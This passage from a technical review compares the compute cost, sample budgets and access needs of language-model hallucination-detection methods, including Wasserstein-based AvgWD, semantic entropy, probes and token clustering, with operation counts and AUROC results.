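For ten answers, AvgWD solves 45 transport problems, one for each pair. Semantic entropy needs up to 90 entailment checks, two for each pair. It needs all 90 only if every answer has a different meaning, because clustering compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster. Ten answers with the same meaning take 18 checks, and a 6/3/1 split takes 24 if the largest cluster forms first and the smallest last. The Radial Dispersion Score needs one average and ten distances. With 384 coordinates per embedding, those distances take 3,840 subtractions.

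Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed 15 methods on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions had short answers, and every sampling method used five extra answers per question. Semantic entropy added 187% to 480% to the normal answering time. Predictive entropy, which uses the same samples but no entailment model, took nearly as long. The difference suggests that entailment checks made up only 2% to 8% of semantic entropy's added time.

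In the same timings, EigenScore, which uses hidden states like AvgWD, took between 80% and 101% as long as semantic entropy, so collecting hidden states does not add much computing time. For a closed model, AvgWD also requires a second, open model to read all ten answers. This adds computation, although reading is faster than writing because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

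### Exact transport and answer length

The running time of an exact transport solver grows roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. Comparing two 20-token answers takes about 20³, or 8,000, steps, and comparing two 200-token answers takes about 8 million. Comparing all 45 pairs takes about 360,000 steps for the shorter answers and 360 million for the longer ones. The solver therefore takes about a thousand times as long when the answers are ten times longer, while generation takes only about ten times as long.

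Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a higher time complexity, but they say only that it "remains within an acceptable range" and give no running time. A rough count of operations supports this claim for short and medium answers. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so ten 200-token answers take 32 trillion operations, nearly 90,000 times the number of solver steps. Each solver step takes longer, however, because a graphics processor performs many of the model's operations at once, while an exact solver works largely in sequence. If one solver step took as long as a thousand of the model's operations, computing the distances would take as long as generating the answers when each answer had about 1,900 tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning can exceed that length.

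The solver also needs the distance from every token in one answer to every token in the other. The detector reduces this work by projecting hidden states to 128 coordinates. With 200-token answers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, the distances for all 45 pairs would take 7.4 billion multiplications without the projection. With it, they take 230 million, plus about 1 billion for the projection. For 20-token answers, the projection takes more multiplications than it saves. The projection does not change the solver's cubic growth.

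### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Sinkhorn's algorithm replaces the exact problem with a smoother one that a computer can solve by repeated multiplication. It adds a term that rewards plans for spreading mass over many routes:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c(x_i,y_j) + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

The smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ controls the strength of this reward. The best plan always has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$, where $K_{ij} = e^{-c(x_i,y_j)/\varepsilon}$, so the algorithm only has to find the numbers $u_i$ and $v_j$. It sets every $v_j$ to 1 and then repeats two updates:

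$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}$$

The first update adjusts the plan so that the right amount of mass leaves each point, and the second adjusts it so that the right amount reaches each destination. Each update disturbs the totals the other has just corrected, but the errors shrink with every round. A round takes about $2n^2$ multiplications for two $n$-token answers, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the length if the number of rounds stays fixed.

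Smoothing biases the distance upward. In the earlier number-line example, where W1 was exactly 1, the smoothed plan gives 1.27 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and 1.00 to two decimal places when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ needs more rounds and can make some $K_{ij}$ too small for the computer to store accurately. The right $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the ground cost, so a setting that suits one layer's vectors may be far too large for another's.

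The bias also gives identical answers a positive distance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 has a distance of 0.27 to itself. Ten copies of the same answer would therefore have an AvgWD above zero, and how far above depends on how that answer's tokens are spread. A common correction subtracts half of each distribution's distance to itself, which reduces 1.27 to 1.06 in the example. For ten answers, this adds ten transport problems to the original 45.

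### Sliced Wasserstein distances

When points lie on a line, sorting them gives the best transport plan without a solver. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this by projecting every token vector onto a random direction, sorting the resulting numbers, and computing the one-dimensional distance, then averaging over many such directions. W2 requires averaging the squared distances and then taking the square root. If the answers differ in length, a single pass through the two sorted lists splits the mass where necessary.

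For $L$ directions and vectors with $d$ coordinates, the work for an answer of length $n$ grows as $L(nd + n\log n)$, which is only slightly faster than linear in $n$. The detector can also project and sort each answer once and reuse the results for all nine pairs that include that answer.

The table gives approximate operation counts for ten answers with 128 coordinates per token. The counts are for 100 rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm, without the correction, and 100 directions for the sliced distance.

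| Tokens per answer | Exact | Sinkhorn | Sliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 million | 5.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 200 | 590 million | 590 million | 29 million |
| 2,000 | 383 billion | 59 billion | 0.3 billion |

Neither approximation reduces computation at 20 tokens. At 200 tokens, Sinkhorn's algorithm needs as many operations as the exact solver, but it may still be faster because a graphics processor can handle all 45 pairs at once. At 2,000 tokens, both approximations greatly reduce computation.

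The sliced distance can rank pairs of answers differently from W2. If every token moves by the same amount in the same direction, the sliced distance is W2 divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$ recovers W2. For other changes, this rescaled distance can be smaller than W2, because projection loses part of the difference between the two shapes. For example, if one answer has its mass split evenly between (1,0) and (−1,0), and another between (0,1) and (0,−1), W2 is 1.41 but the rescaled sliced distance is 0.85.

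Ding and colleagues used an exact solver throughout, so their results do not show how either approximation affects AUROC. Even a small loss of accuracy could remove their narrow lead over the best baselines.

### Stopping early

Some questions need fewer than ten answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy after each new answer and stop once the variance of the estimate is low enough. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the share of answers with each meaning, updates it with every answer, and uses it to calculate the expected entropy and its variance. The published stopping rule has its inequality reversed, so it would stop when the variance is high.

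Suppose the answers to a question can have two possible meanings, and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at first. After two answers with the same meaning, the ordinary discrete estimate of semantic entropy is 0, as if the model were certain. The Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats, because two answers are weak evidence. After ten answers with the same meaning, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.25 nats.

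Token probabilities speed this up. If the first answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings of it can only add to the total. With only two possible meanings, the entropy then cannot exceed 0.33 nats, so even a single answer can be informative. In practice the number of meanings is unknown, so the method averages over possible numbers, using frequencies learned from 200 training prompts.

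The tests used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on four sets of questions. With two answers per question, the Bayesian estimate's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, the advantage was 0.003 to 0.03. Letting the number of answers vary between questions helped further, and the method needed 59% as many answers as standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC.

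At that rate, the system would draw about six answers instead of ten. The waiting time may fall by less or even rise, because the system has to examine each answer before deciding whether to draw another, whereas it can generate a fixed batch of ten in parallel. The method also needs token probabilities. McCabe and colleagues' correction for unseen meanings needs only the text, but it improves the estimate made from ten answers and doesn't reduce how many are drawn.

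### Predicting scatter from the prompt

A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and predicts, from the prompt alone, whether sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy. Only training the probe requires sampling answers. The model must process the prompt to answer it anyway, so using the probe adds almost no computation.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, compared such probes with sampling on seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also introduced their own method, which trains a small network to predict the whole distribution of answer embeddings from one hidden state of the prompt. Its risk score is the Rényi entropy of that predicted distribution $q$:

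$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z)^2\,dz$$

The integral is large when the predicted embeddings $z$ cluster tightly and small when they spread out. The network predicts a mixture of bell curves, for which the integral has an exact formula, so the method draws no samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over the seven models. "Embedding spread", which the new method tries to predict, is the standard deviation of the sampled answers' embeddings.

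| Method | Answers sampled per question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Embedding spread | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |

Replacing semantic entropy with its probe lowered performance by 0.045 on TriviaQA and 0.035 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The probe trained on correctness labels outperformed the semantic entropy probe on both, and even beat semantic entropy itself on MMLU. Anyone with enough labelled answers may therefore not need to sample multiple outputs to measure their scatter, even during training.

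Semantic Self-Distillation appears to match the embedding spread it imitates, but this comparison used embeddings compressed to 16 coordinates. With 128 coordinates, the embedding spread scored 0.757 on TriviaQA, about 0.05 above Semantic Self-Distillation, whose network could not use the extra detail when trained on only 4,000 prompts. Moving a trained network from one question set to the other lowered its score by a further 0.04 to 0.05 on average in the three models tested.

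Predicting the spread of answers may have one advantage over sampling them. If all 32 sampled answers agree, the sampled spread is zero whether they are right or wrong, but the predicted spread can still vary from question to question. Phillips and colleagues think this partly explains their results on TriviaQA. It could help with errors that the model repeats consistently, although they did not test those errors separately.

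Training first requires sampling 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts. This makes 128,000 answers, as many as AvgWD would draw for 12,800 questions. A service with heavy traffic would soon save more computation than training used, but someone checking a few hundred answers would not. A probe could learn to predict AvgWD in the same way, since the training procedure needs only a score for each prompt.

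### Adding up probabilities within one answer

Cao and colleagues' method, Semantic Token Clustering, needs one answer and no training labels. Before use, it groups the model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, so that "TV" and "television" fall into the same cluster. This one-time step took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes per model.

As the model writes, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in the chosen token's cluster and any others that match the beginning of the remaining text, such as "tele" when the answer continues with "television". It multiplies these totals over the whole answer and subtracts the product from 1 to get the risk. If "television" has a probability of 0.5 and "TV", in the same cluster, has 0.3, a one-token answer gets a risk of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Embedding distances make different numbers such as 1648 and 1658 look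 alike, so the method keeps numerals out of the embedding clusters.

The method added only 0.5% to 7% to the answering time. Its AUROC was 0.016 to 0.068 higher than semantic entropy's in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with GPT-4.1 judging whether answers were correct. Semantic entropy used only five extra samples, which may have weakened it. Token probabilities alone also worked well on these short answers. On TriviaQA, the probability of the answer beat semantic entropy on every model, and adding the clusters raised AUROC by only 0.011 to 0.022.

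The risk score would be harder to use on long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a cluster probability of 0.99, their product is 0.37 and the risk score is 0.63, although every token was nearly certain. The score would then largely measure length, as the unnormalised probability of an answer does. Clustering single tokens also cannot identify two sentences that have the same meaning but a different word order.

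### Sample budgets and access

The table compares the number of sampled answers each method uses per question and the access it needs. The figure for adaptive sampling assumes that the 59% result applies to a budget of ten.

| Method | Sampled answers | Access to the model | Main work after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvgWD and EigenWD | 10 | Hidden states, or a second open model | 45 transport problems |
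| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Text | Up to 90 entailment checks |
| Radial Dispersion Score | 10 | Text; token probabilities for the weighted version | 10 distances to a centre |
| Adaptive semantic entropy | About 6 on average | Token probabilities | Entailment checks after each answer |
| MMD-Flagger | 50, at ten temperatures | Control of temperature; hidden states or attention for some versions | 10 MMD calculations |
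| Semantic Divergence Metrics | 40, over ten paraphrases | Text | Sentence clustering and one transport problem |
| Semantic entropy probes | 0 | Hidden states | One small classifier |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0 | Hidden states | One small network |
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0 | Token probabilities and embeddings | Sums of probabilities |

If answers average 200 tokens, AvgWD requires generating 2,000 tokens per question, Semantic Divergence Metrics 8,000 and MMD-Flagger 10,000. Semantic Divergence Metrics also needs a model to write ten paraphrases of each question. The extra tokens used by the last two methods have not been shown to improve accuracy.

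The methods that take the least computation require the most access to the model. The three that require no sampling all depend on hidden states or token probabilities, which many companies withhold. Users of those companies' models must use methods that compare text, or a second model that reads it. Of these, Nguyen and colleagues' unweighted radial score takes the least computation after sampling, but it still requires several answers.

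Where the access exists, a score that takes little compute could be used to select questions for more sampling. If Semantic Token Clustering were run on every answer and AvgWD only on the riskiest fifth, the average number of extra answers per question would fall from ten to two. However, AvgWD would not be run on any fabrication that the first score rated as safe.
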